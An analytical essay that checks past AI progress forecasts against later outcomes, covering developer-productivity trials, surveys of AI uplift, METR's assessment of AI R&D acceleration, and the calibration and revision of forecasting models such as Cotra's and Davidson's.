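The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Machine-learning experts predicted a 38% cut and economists 39%. With AI, tasks actually took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. After finishing, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

This result is below Jurkovic's range, but it isn't a miss, because it measures how fast experienced volunteers work on code they know very well, not the pace of AI research. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of their setting that might explain the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. They warned against concluding that AI would slow developers down in other settings. The trial is stronger evidence about how people judge uplift. Forecasters who relied on programmers' impressions in early 2025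 were relying on people who could be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

A second trial began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, estimated that AI changed task times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero. The estimates correspond to speedups of about 1.2x and 1.04x.

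The true speedup was probably larger. More developers now refused to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20, which is the kind of task where AI helps most. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove away some people who disliked working without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once while doing other work, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

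Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they depend on respondents' judgment. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Speed overstates the benefit when people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

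Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in the first trial had expected almost the same gain in speed, since cutting time by 24% means working 1.3 times as fast, but the trial measured a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also reviewed seven people who had reported gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the finished work in two of these cases, and was confident that both people had exaggerated.

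The company surveys closest to the forecast have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the survey was poorly framed. The AI Futures Project nevertheless used two Anthropic staff surveys as one guide to how fast uplift was growing. Reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026. If employees exaggerated to the same degree both times, uplift still grew quickly. But the earlier figure is the median of 30 heavy users and the later one is a geometric mean, so the change of group and method may explain part of the rise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, settled on 2x for coding in mid-2026 and treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound.

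METR's November 2026 pilot compared two AI models on one fixed task. Nobody had to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit, so the pilot avoids the problem of unwilling participants. But it can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

### The November 2026 reassessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the pace of progress directly, by comparing how quickly Anthropic's models were improving with their earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing records, surveys and about 15 interviews. The team concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to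 AI assistance.

The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

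Comparing this with Jurkovic's range of 5% to 60% requires converting it to a speedup in algorithmic progress alone. Under the April 2025 model's assumptions, algorithms produced half of AI progress in 2024 and growth in compute produced the other half. If total progress doubles while compute grows as before, algorithmic progress has to triple. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it makes algorithmic progress 2.6 times as fast, or 160% faster. The same calculation gives a 64% speedup for the estimate that includes other companies' models and 16% for METR's lowest figure.

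The central estimate for Anthropic is therefore far above Jurkovic's range, and the estimate with other companies is just above it. Neither clearly shows that the forecast was wrong, because the range was for the moment when a public model first saturated RE-Bench, and by October 2026 Anthropic's internal models may have been well past that point. METR's baseline also runs from March 2024 to October 2025, not just through 2024.

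The new estimate also weakens the verdict that uplift was lagging the scenario, which depicted a 1.9x uplift in AI software research at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that METR's result puts reality several months ahead of AI 2027. The calculation above supports this if it uses the figure for Anthropic alone, 2.6x. With other companies' models included, the figure is about 1.6x and uplift still lags the scenario.

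## Were there more misses than honest ranges would produce?

A perfectly calibrated forecaster misses one 90% range in ten, so a list of misses means little without the total number of ranges. The table below covers forecasts with a stated probability and an outcome that is now at least roughly known. For the test scores and the Olympiad, it shows where the outcome fell, as a percentile of the forecast.

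| Quantity | Forecasters | Stated range | Later value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run by end of 2024 | XPT superforecasters | $10 million to $70 million (90%) | Probably hundreds of millions | Outside, higher |
| FLOP per dollar by end of 2024 | XPT superforecasters | 3.6×10^17 to 1.5×10^18 (90%) | 4.2×10^18 | Outside, higher |
| MATH score | XPT superforecasters | 5th to 95th percentile (90%) | 91st percentile | Inside |
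| MMLU score | XPT superforecasters | 5th to 95th percentile (90%) | 93rd percentile | Inside |
| QuALITY score | XPT superforecasters | 5th to 95th percentile (90%) | 80th percentile | Inside |
| Date of Olympiad gold | XPT superforecasters | 5th to 95th percentile (90%) | 2nd percentile | Outside, earlier |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | Lifland and Jurkovic | 2.5 to 9 months (80%) | About 4 months | Inside |
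| Lead of internal models over public ones | Lifland and Jurkovic | 0.25 to 6 months (80%) | 1.4 months in one case | Inside |
| 80% time horizon when RE-Bench saturates | Lifland | 0.5 to 15 hours (80%) | About 3 hours | Probably inside |
| First Millennium Prize problem solved with AI | LEAP experts | 2027 to after 2040 (80%) | 2026 | Outside, earlier |

Four of the ten outcomes fell outside their ranges, all on the side of faster progress. If the six 90% ranges and four 80% ranges were honest, they would produce 6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4 misses on average.

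Some of these results could change. LEAP's experts were forecasting official recognition of a solution, which has not happened yet, and nobody has confirmed that an AI system has saturated RE-Bench. The Olympiad result depends on which forecast is used, since the gold medal was inside the 90% range of the tournament's domain experts.

The second table lists weaker comparisons, with re-estimates in place of observed outcomes or confidence intervals of past trends in place of predictive intervals.

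| Kind | Quantity and source | Stated range | Later value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate | High-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues | 4.6 to 17 trillion words (90%) | 48 to 120 trillion, without repeats | Outside, higher |
| Re-estimate | Low-quality text, Villalobos and colleagues | 69 to 71,000 trillion words (90%) | 240 trillion, with repeats | Inside |
| Re-estimate | Yearly algorithmic progress, Direct Approach | 1.6x to 4.5x (80%) | 3x | Inside |
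| Re-estimate | Halving time for image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu | 4 to 25 months (95%) | 7.6 months, for language models | Inside |
| Re-estimate | Halving time for language models, Ho and colleagues | 5 to 14 months (95%) | 7.6 or about 31 months | Disputed |
| Past trend | Yearly compute growth, notable models, Epoch AI | 2.7x to 3.8x (90%) | A little over 4x | Outside, higher |
| Past trend | Yearly compute growth, largest models, Epoch AI | 5.9x to 8.0x (90%) | A little over 4x | Outside, lower |
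| Past trend | Doubling time of training sets, Villalobos and colleagues | 11.2 to 20.9 months | 7.6 months | Outside, faster |

### How many misses chance allows

If *n* ranges are independent and each has a chance *q* of missing, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

C(*n*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* ranges miss. For ten 90% ranges this gives a 35% chance of no misses, 39% of one and 19% of two. That leaves about 7% for three or more. The chance of five or more is about 0.2%.

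The same reasoning for the first table's mix of 80% and 90% ranges gives a 4% chance of four or more misses, so its record is fairly surprising. Changing one row to use the domain experts' Olympiad forecast leaves three misses. The chance of three or more is 15%, which would make the record ordinary.

These figures assume that one miss doesn't change the chance of another. At the other extreme, all ten 90% ranges depend on a single cause and fail together, so there is a 90% chance that none misses and a 10% chance that all do. The average is still one miss, but the chance of three or more is now 10%. The chance of five or more is also 10%, about 60 times as high as when the misses are independent. In one intermediate case, the ranges form two independent groups of five, and each group fails together. The chance of five or more misses is then 19%.

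AI inputs are closer to the second extreme. Capable models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the chips and researchers needed to produce more capable models. A boom raises spending, chip supply and test scores together, and a slump would hold them all down. Chip prices are a partial exception, because heavy demand can push them up. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) describes a question whose outcome was far outside expectations after cryptocurrency mining drove up the price of graphics chips.

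Also, six of the ten lines in the first table come from the same group of forecasters, so adding another of its forecasts would show very little. For example, according to a correction in the discussion under Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* (2023), the superforecasters' median for the largest training run by 2030 was $100 million and their 95th percentile was $250 million. Grok 4 probably cost $490 million in 2025, and later runs can't lower the record, so this range was probably too low as well, but anyone who knew how low the 2024 forecast was could have guessed that.

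A forecaster who knows that inputs are correlated can still give each range the right width, so correlation doesn't excuse a narrow range. But because the inputs move together, a single boom is closer to one test of the forecasters than to ten.

### Failures get more attention

People tend to write retrospectives about forecasts that failed in a surprising way. Suppose forecasters publish 40 honest 90% ranges and four miss. If writers discuss all four misses but only six of the 36 ranges that held, readers will see misses in four of the ten ranges discussed, the same share as in the first table.

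Deadlines can have a similar effect even when nobody chooses what to report. Dillon looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when AI developments would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast and five of those before the 25th percentile. But a question about a distant event can resolve soon only if the event comes early, so Dillon also looked at the unresolved questions. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the analysis. Their probabilities implied that about seven of the 11 would happen, but four did. With the unresolved questions included, the forecasters seem to have expected slightly too much progress, although the sample is small.

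The same correction applies to the 2022 AI Impacts survey. Alexander compared its milestones with events up to 2023. His range for each milestone ran from the year by which experts gave it a 10% chance of happening to the year by which they gave it a 90% chance. He calls this a 90% interval, but it covers 80%. Nine of the 32 milestones had happened, eight of them before the 10% year. In the 2016 survey, only the milestone of beating people at the video game Angry Birds was outside its range, because AI had still not done it.

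Eight out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a milestone that arrives within months of a survey is very likely to come before its 10% date. A fairer comparison includes the milestones that hadn't happened. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey, so at least five of the other 29 came too early. If each of those 29 had a 10% chance of doing so, about three should have, and the chance of five or more would be about 16%. The true chance for honest ranges is lower because so little time had passed, but the milestones were hardly independent, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the new ones. The three earlier achievements are harder to excuse. One was winning at poker, which AI had done in 2019 but the experts expected in 2027.

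### Forecasts collected before the outcome

Forecasting platforms avoid much of this selection because they choose their questions before anyone knows the answers. Dillon also examined 16 Metaculus questions about numbers, such as how many machines would pass a performance threshold. He used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid counting forecasts made when the answer was already obvious. About eight outcomes should have fallen between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but only two did. Both were counts of research papers, which are fairly easy to extrapolate. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be 0.2%. Progress was faster than forecast on eight questions and slower on the other eight.

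The grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy (2023) analyzed 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament it had commissioned. For each question, it calculated the percentile of the forecast distribution where the outcome fell. If forecasts are well calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a statistical test showed no clear departure from that pattern. Progress on benchmarks was faster than forecast and progress on computing was slower, although one of the computing measures covered supercomputers that are mostly used for work other than AI.

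The tails look worse than the test result implies. When progress fell short of the median forecast, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With honest ranges, only one shortfall in five would be below the 10th percentile. If about half of the outcomes fell short, more than a quarter of all outcomes were below the 10th percentile, rather than the expected tenth. With 69 questions, the test can detect only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more, so it could easily have failed to detect this one.

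Metaculus analyzed its community's forecasts on 88 numerical AI questions. The forecasts had an average error score of 0.096, where lower is better, against 0.172 for a forecast that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. They were clearly informative, but one of the analysts said the worst were overconfident.

A smaller contest shows how much the choice of forecasters can matter. In 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four AI benchmarks from the platform Hypermind. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. The best scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the upper tails of the forecasts. Results on the other two benchmarks, which tested video recognition and resistance to deliberately altered images, were less surprising, and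 progress on the second was slower than forecast.

Hypermind's software limited how wide forecasters could make their ranges. Lifland, who took part, thought that without the limit his range would have had a 40% chance of including the MMLU result, but only about a 10% chance for MATH. Timing also mattered, because the MATH result came out on the day the forecast fell due.

In the second year, Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, but the MATH result fell within their range. It was possible to set these ranges properly. Steinhardt made his own forecasts a month before Hypermind's closed. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast, and that Metaculus did about as well.

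The AI Digest survey for 2025 had the best coverage, with 77% of individuals' 80% ranges including the outcome, though on only seven questions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, publicly grades every prediction it has made for the year ahead. Of 69 predictions so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. These are yes-or-no predictions without stated probabilities, so there is no way to tell whether 33 hits is too few.

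### Narrow ranges or a few bad inputs?

One explanation is that forecasters' ranges were generally too narrow. Superforecasters, a panel of experts, data researchers and the Metaculus community all missed, using different methods in different years. The Metaculus errors were in both directions, as one would expect if people overestimated what they knew. Some of the ranges that held were very wide. Lifland's range for the time horizon at saturation spans a factor of 30, and the range for the lead of internal models spans a factor of 24. By comparison, the tournament's range for training costs spans a factor of seven, and the old range for high-quality text spans less than a factor of four.

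The other explanation is that a few badly chosen inputs account for most of the misses. The superforecasters started from outdated figures for both training costs and chip prices. Without those two questions, the first table has two misses in eight, and honest ranges would produce at least that many about one time in three. The text estimate failed because of an assumption about which web pages developers could use. Other people gave ranges that contained the outcome on similar questions, including the tournament's domain experts on the Olympiad and Steinhardt on MMLU.

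The results in the first table fit the second explanation slightly better. They would be about 1.3 times as likely if the superforecasters' ranges had a 50% chance of missing and everyone else's were honest as they would be if every range had a 40% chance of missing. Even this small advantage comes from singling out the superforecasters after seeing where the misses were.

The Metaculus samples are better evidence, and they favor the first explanation. Only two of Dillon's 16 outcomes fell inside ranges that should have held half of them, and Open Philanthropy found too many large shortfalls. Ranges for numerical AI questions were probably too narrow up to 2023, though the AI Digest survey suggests that this isn't true of every group or year. There is much less evidence that forecasters generally underestimate the speed of progress. All four misses in the first table are on the fast side,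 but they come from one boom, and the errors in both Metaculus samples went in both directions.

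## What do the misses have in common?

One way to test a proposed cause of the misses is to correct only that mistake in the forecast and check whether the new range contains the later value. Several plausible causes fail this test or pass it only in part.

### Using a past trend's interval as a forecast

When data fit a trend closely, the confidence interval for the trend is narrow, and it can be too narrow to use as a range for the future. Villalobos and colleagues used such an interval to project the growth of training sets, which then grew faster than its upper bound.

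*Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four reasons why a forecast from past data can be wrong. The next value includes random error, the estimated trend is imprecise, the chosen model may be the wrong one, and the process that produced the past data may not continue. Standard software usually accounts only for the random error, and a confidence interval for a trend accounts only for the imprecise estimate.

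Hernandez and Brown measured six record-setting image classifiers but gave no uncertainty interval, which makes their data a good worked example. AlexNet came out in mid-2012, and the most efficient network was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet in September 2014, 11 times in April 2017, 21 times in July 2017, 25 times in July 2018 and 44 times in May 2019. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these figures rises by 0.76 doublings a year, or 1.7x growth a year. The points lie close to the line, so the usual formula gives a narrow 90% confidence interval of 1.6x to 1.8x a year.

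That formula assumes that efficiency scatters around a fixed line and always returns to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, assume instead that each year's growth is an average rate plus a random shock, and that the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. The shocks therefore accumulate. If *K* is the estimated size of a typical shock and *m* is the number of past yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is

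*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The term *τ*²/*m* comes from not knowing the average rate exactly, and *τ* comes from future shocks. When the average is estimated from five past changes, its imprecision accounts for only a sixth of the squared error one year ahead, but half of it five years ahead. Farmer and Lafond tested their approach by forecasting from past cost data for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer. The approach described the size of the errors well, especially once they allowed part of one year's shock to carry over into the next.

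For the image classifiers, this model gives a 90% range of 1.2x to 2.4x a year over the following five years, counting the two networks from 2017 as one step. It still assumes that the average rate stays the same. If the modeler thinks the number of doublings per year is equally likely to stay the same, halve or double, the range widens to 1.1x to 3.6x.

| What the range allows for | Growth per year | Gain over five years |
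|---|---|---|
| Imprecise estimate of the trend | 1.6x to 1.8x | 9x to 21x |
| Also yearly shocks that accumulate | 1.2x to 2.4x | 3x to 85x |
| Also a change in the average rate | 1.1x to 3.6x | 1.3x to 600x |

Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated 2.5x a year for image classifiers, which only the widest range contains. The equal chances are made up, and a modeler who thought a change unlikely would get a narrower range. Six data points are too few to show how likely a change is, so the modeler has to judge that from other evidence, such as the history of other technologies.

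Farmer and Lafond found that the fastest-improving technologies were also the least predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, fell by an average of 57% a year, but in a typical year the change differed from that average by a factor of about 2.3. Many AI inputs grow at least as fast as sequencing costs fell, which is a reason to expect them to be hard to predict too.

Correcting this mistake would have made the range for training sets almost wide enough. To include the later doubling time of 7.6 months, the fast side of the range would have had to be 2.6 times as wide, measured in doublings per year. With ten years of data and a two-year horizon, accounting for accumulating shocks makes a range about 2.4 times as wide. Even a small allowance for a change in the average rate would have covered the rest.

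### Borrowed measures and changed definitions

Cotra estimated algorithmic progress for transformative AI from image classifiers, a field where progress turned out to be slow. Using translation, which is closer to today's language models, would probably have led her to overestimate progress instead. The translation result already described implies progress of about 4x a year. Hernandez and Brown also found that the Transformer needed nine times fewer operations than a Google translation system from a year earlier, which implies about 9x a year. Later studies of language models found about 3x.

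A range that covered both fields would have contained the later value, but it would have been very wide. Hernandez and Brown had said that how far their trends applied to other tasks was an open question. Estimates agree much better now that researchers measure language models directly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, although one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

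Even within one field, a change of definition can move a number far outside its old range. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates progress of 16x to 60x a year. Ho and colleagues had found about 3x, but their figure covers 2012 to 2023 and only the main phase of training. MIRI's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later phases in which developers refine a model. MIRI also fitted its trend only to models that reached a given level of ability with less computation than any earlier model. The two numbers therefore measure different things, and a modeler who entered 3x in 2024 could mistake the 60x estimate for evidence of a large error.

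The 2022 estimate of high-quality text still misses under the old definition, because the new estimate is well above the old range even without counting repeated readings. For the Millennium Prize Problems, however, whether the LEAP experts' forecast missed depends on the definition, since it hasn't missed if only official recognition counts.

### Old and secret numbers

Updating the superforecasters' outdated starting point would probably have been enough to correct their error on training costs. If they had started from GPT-4's estimated $43 million instead of $10 million and expected the same growth, their range would have been $43 million to $300 million, which probably includes the cost of the largest run of 2024.

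The right starting figure would not have been enough for the AI Digest survey's revenue question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that many respondents who explained their answers extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. From the right starting figure, that gives at most $19.2 billion, well short of the outcome. Epoch AI also considered whether people had misread the question as asking for total revenue for the year, which would be lower than the annualized rate at the end of the year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to the annualized rate and only two to the full year, so misreading was probably not the main problem.

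An old figure for a growing quantity is too low, so forecasts based on it are usually too low. But the median forecast for the SWE-bench Verified score was too high, even though some respondents started from a record of 55% when OpenAI had already announced 71.7%. Secrecy can lead to errors in either direction, because forecasters have to guess how much companies are hiding. In 2020, Cotra allowed for large unpublished training runs and seems to have guessed too high.

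### Feedback and new methods

Better AI attracts investment and helps with research, and either effect can turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. Even a weak effect matters a great deal if it compounds. The ten doublings of the time horizon in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast would take 45 months at a steady pace, but only 29 if each took 10% less time than the one before. If the doublings kept shortening at that rate, infinitely many would fit within the same 45 months. Something would stop the acceleration long before then, but the earlier trend doesn't show when.

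New methods can break a trend without any feedback. In 2024, developers introduced reasoning models, which do more computation on a problem before they answer. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies a bend in the growth of time horizons around that year. Reasoning models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, three years after participants in the forecasting tournament made their predictions.

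Including feedback in a model does not guarantee a better forecast, though. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model let investment and AI assistance speed up progress, but its effective compute grew only about 2.5x a year at first, compared with about 12x in later data. Feedback multiplies the starting rate, so it can't correct one that is much too low. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have effects. If so, that feedback explains little of the error up to 2025, and growing investment is the likelier explanation.

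Forecasters who follow the field closely have changed their minds about these effects in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved its estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated within three years. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported that its author, who had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, now expected faster progress, partly because more useful AI systems speed up AI research.

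### Single values in place of ranges

Hobbhahn objected to the fixed values in Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He thought the halving times for algorithms and for the price of computing should both be distributions that change over time.

Hobbhahn also disagreed with many of the values. In his best-guess version, algorithms doubled in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of every 2 to 3.5, and the system needed about one-thirtieth of the computing power Cotra had assumed. He also gave less weight to the hypotheses based on evolution and the genome. Together these changes moved the median date from about 2052 to about 2036. Because he had kept the single values, he also gave a personal forecast, with a median of 2041 and a somewhat wider spread, to allow for uncertainty the model left out.

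Hobbhahn was right to object to single values, but a distribution would have contained the later estimate only if it had been very wide. Entering Cotra's 2 to 3.5 years as a range would have allowed for growth of 1.2x to 1.4x a year. Hobbhahn's best guess corresponds to 1.5x to 1.7x, and his "aggressive" version to 1.7x to 2x. All of these are well below the later estimate of 3x. Hobbhahn had two more years of evidence than Cotra and moved the input in the right direction, but not far enough.

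He moved another input in the wrong direction, estimating that the price of computing would fall more slowly than Cotra expected. He withdrew that estimate in December 2023. His figures were for arithmetic at a higher numerical precision than AI developers normally use, and chips had improved faster at the lower precision.

### The input with the least research behind it

Cotra had studied algorithmic progress less than her other inputs, but her result was very sensitive to it. If physical compute grows 1.85x a year, raising algorithmic progress from 1.3x to 3x a year roughly halves the time needed to reach a given level of effective compute. If the requirement is a million times the present level, a modeler who kept 1.3x would have to make it about 850 times smaller to get the same date as with 3x.

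Much of the public argument was about the requirement. According to Alexander, critics objected that the hypotheses were strange. One of them estimates the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution by counting only nematode worms, treating the other animals' share as negligible. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem by arguing that such a complicated model might depend on only one or two inputs. He thought the crucial one was Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, and mentioned algorithmic progress only briefly.

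Davidson's model is sensitive to growth in effective compute too. *Takeoff speeds update*, which revises the model with data up to early 2025, reports that changing the growth rates, but not the estimate of what AI could already do, moves the date of full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034.

More research in 2020 probably wouldn't have led Cotra to an estimate of 3x, because she knew of only one systematic study of algorithmic progress in modern machine learning. But more research could have shown her how weak the evidence was and led her to widen her range. She let readers change the inputs, which is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, but her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

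### Did forecasters want a respectable answer?

Some critics think the causes above miss the point because social pressure shaped the inputs. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for evidence against his view of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked. He believed that the foundation and its allies in Oxford had promoted the badly founded beliefs that AI was more than 30 years away and that the risk of ruin was below 10%, and had let those beliefs control funding. A stronger version of the charge is that the date came before the inputs, so if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have changed some other input to keep the result respectable.

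There is some evidence of such pressure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to the foundation, who took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would draw people into AI who would ignore the danger. Yudkowsky adds that when the foundation held a contest for challenges to its views, all the money went to arguments for later dates and lower risk. Experts in other fields have also made long-lasting errors in one direction. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades, and they list herding and vested interests among the possible sources of bias in expert opinion.

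Other evidence counts against it. In 2017, eight staff members of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a forecast for artificial general intelligence without seeing the others'. Six of their median dates fell between 2024 and 2035, and the median of all eight was 2034. An engineer on Davidson's model says its basic argument, which led to earlier dates than Cotra's, existed by December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. A commenter points out that the tournament's superforecasters, who didn't work for the foundation, expected far less spending on training than Cotra did. If they had been trying to please the foundation, they would presumably have given higher numbers.

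Yudkowsky replied that the superforecasters might have sensed that the foundation welcomed disagreement only in the direction of later dates. That is possible, but then forecasts that agreed with Cotra's and forecasts later than hers would both support the hypothesis, which makes it hard to test. Early drafts would be better evidence. The hypothesis would have strong support if they showed Cotra changing inputs after she saw the resulting date, and much weaker support if she had fixed the inputs first or if anonymous forecasts were no earlier than signed ones.

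The published inputs allow a partial check of whether pressure to sound cautious made the forecasts too slow. An author aiming for a late date would have reason to make every input slow, but Cotra's forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2025 was about twice as high as the actual cost seems to have been. Her downward adjustment to algorithmic progress is more consistent with such pressure. But even if pressure explained the whole adjustment, it would account for only about 30% of the gap between her rate and 3x, because most of the gap was already in the study she started from. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected human-level AI by 2030 and had no obvious reason to sound cautious, yet the respondents still underestimated revenue by almost half.

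### Which causes push in one direction?

Most of these mistakes can make a forecast either too high or too low. A borrowed measure may come from a slower or faster field, and a new definition may include more or less than the old one. A trend interval is too narrow on both sides. Single values and neglected inputs don't push a forecast either way, but they make errors harder to notice. Old numbers, however, usually make forecasts of growing quantities too low. Feedback also makes forecasts too low during a boom, though it would make them too high in a slump, when falling investment slows progress and drives away more investors. Social pressure moves forecasts toward what the forecaster's audience finds reasonable, which for AI 2027's readers might well be an early date.

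Four of the forecasts with stated probabilities missed, and in all four cases change came faster than predicted. Old data explain the miss on training costs and probably much of the miss on chip prices. The Olympiad gold followed the arrival of reasoning models, and whether the fourth counts as a miss depends on how one defines a solved Millennium Prize Problem. Using a trend's confidence interval as a forecast led to errors in both directions among the weaker comparisons, but to none of these four misses.

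The Metaculus questions also had errors in both directions, which overly narrow ranges can explain but outdated numbers can't. AI 2027 assumed too much acceleration. The time horizon was keeping pace with the model's central path when the AI Futures Project graded the forecast, but it had probably fallen well behind a year later.

A slump in AI investment would help to separate these explanations. Old numbers would cause few misses if spending had stopped growing. If forecasters' ranges are too narrow, outcomes should still fall outside them about as often as before, but most would be slower than forecast.

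## How were the models revised, and would better inputs have been enough?

Forecasters have revised three of the main models since 2022. Cotra mostly relaxed her definition of the AI she was forecasting. An update of Davidson's model raised its growth rates and cut its compute requirement. AI 2027 rebuilt its model, which gave later dates, and then added new inputs.

### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

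In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her main reason, according to *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), was that a narrower system would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought a system that automated most machine-learning research and engineering would suffice, because it could speed up the development of everything else. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers working ten times as fast would need one year. A system that automates a single field can also probably be smaller than one that automates them all.

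Her next two reasons lowered the compute requirement, which in her model depends partly on the "effective horizon length", roughly how long a system has to work before it gets a useful training signal. Cotra had assumed that transformative AI must be able to learn difficult new skills quickly, and would have to practice this on tasks lasting hours. She now thought AI could accelerate AI research without that ability. She also gave significant weight to simply scaling up a language model, which gets a signal about once a second. Her old short-horizon hypothesis averaged 32 seconds, so this version needs about a thirtieth as much compute as that one.

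Measured inputs came lower on her list. Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecast, and the last item was a nearly tenfold correction to her estimate of how much computation a dollar buys. She attributed most of the revision to further thought and discussion, not events. The list doesn't include a faster rate of past algorithmic progress. One reader asked about this, having heard from Jaime Sevilla and others that efficiency was doubling every year instead of every 2.5 years.

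Some evidence pointed to later dates. Cotra's model bases the size of the AI system on estimates of the brain, then calculates how much training data a system of that size needs. She had assumed that a system ten times larger needs 6.3 times as much data, but the Chinchilla results implied ten times as much. A better training method therefore raised the model's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, which puzzled some readers. The increase makes sense only if the brain determines how large the system must be. A forecaster who starts from a target level of performance should expect a better training method to reduce the compute needed.

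Cotra's distribution moved earlier and became narrower. Her probability rose from 10% to 60% over 32 years in the 2020 forecast (2032 to 2064) and over 24 years in the 2022 forecast (2026 to 2050). Epoch AI lists 80% ranges of 2031 to after 2100 for the 2020 model and 2026 to 2077 for her 2022 view. The 2022 forecast adds almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, but one a year over the following decade. Cotra explained that spending on training could grow quickly from a low base but would be hard to keep increasing once it reached tens of billions of dollars. One reader objected that this shape requires a lot of confidence about when spending will slow.

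### Davidson's model with newer data

John Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model first raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5x a year to about 12x, which moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox then lowered the compute requirement for full automation. In Davidson's model, effective compute has to grow a millionfold to get from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. Crox could therefore calculate the requirement from an estimate of what current AI can do. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Full automation would then take about 2×10^32 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed.

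With Davidson's original growth rates, the lower requirement would move the date from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028. Crox also allowed for slower growth in budgets and research staff, and ended with a central scenario of 2027 or 2028, an aggressive one of 2026 and a conservative one of 2035, for an average of 2030.

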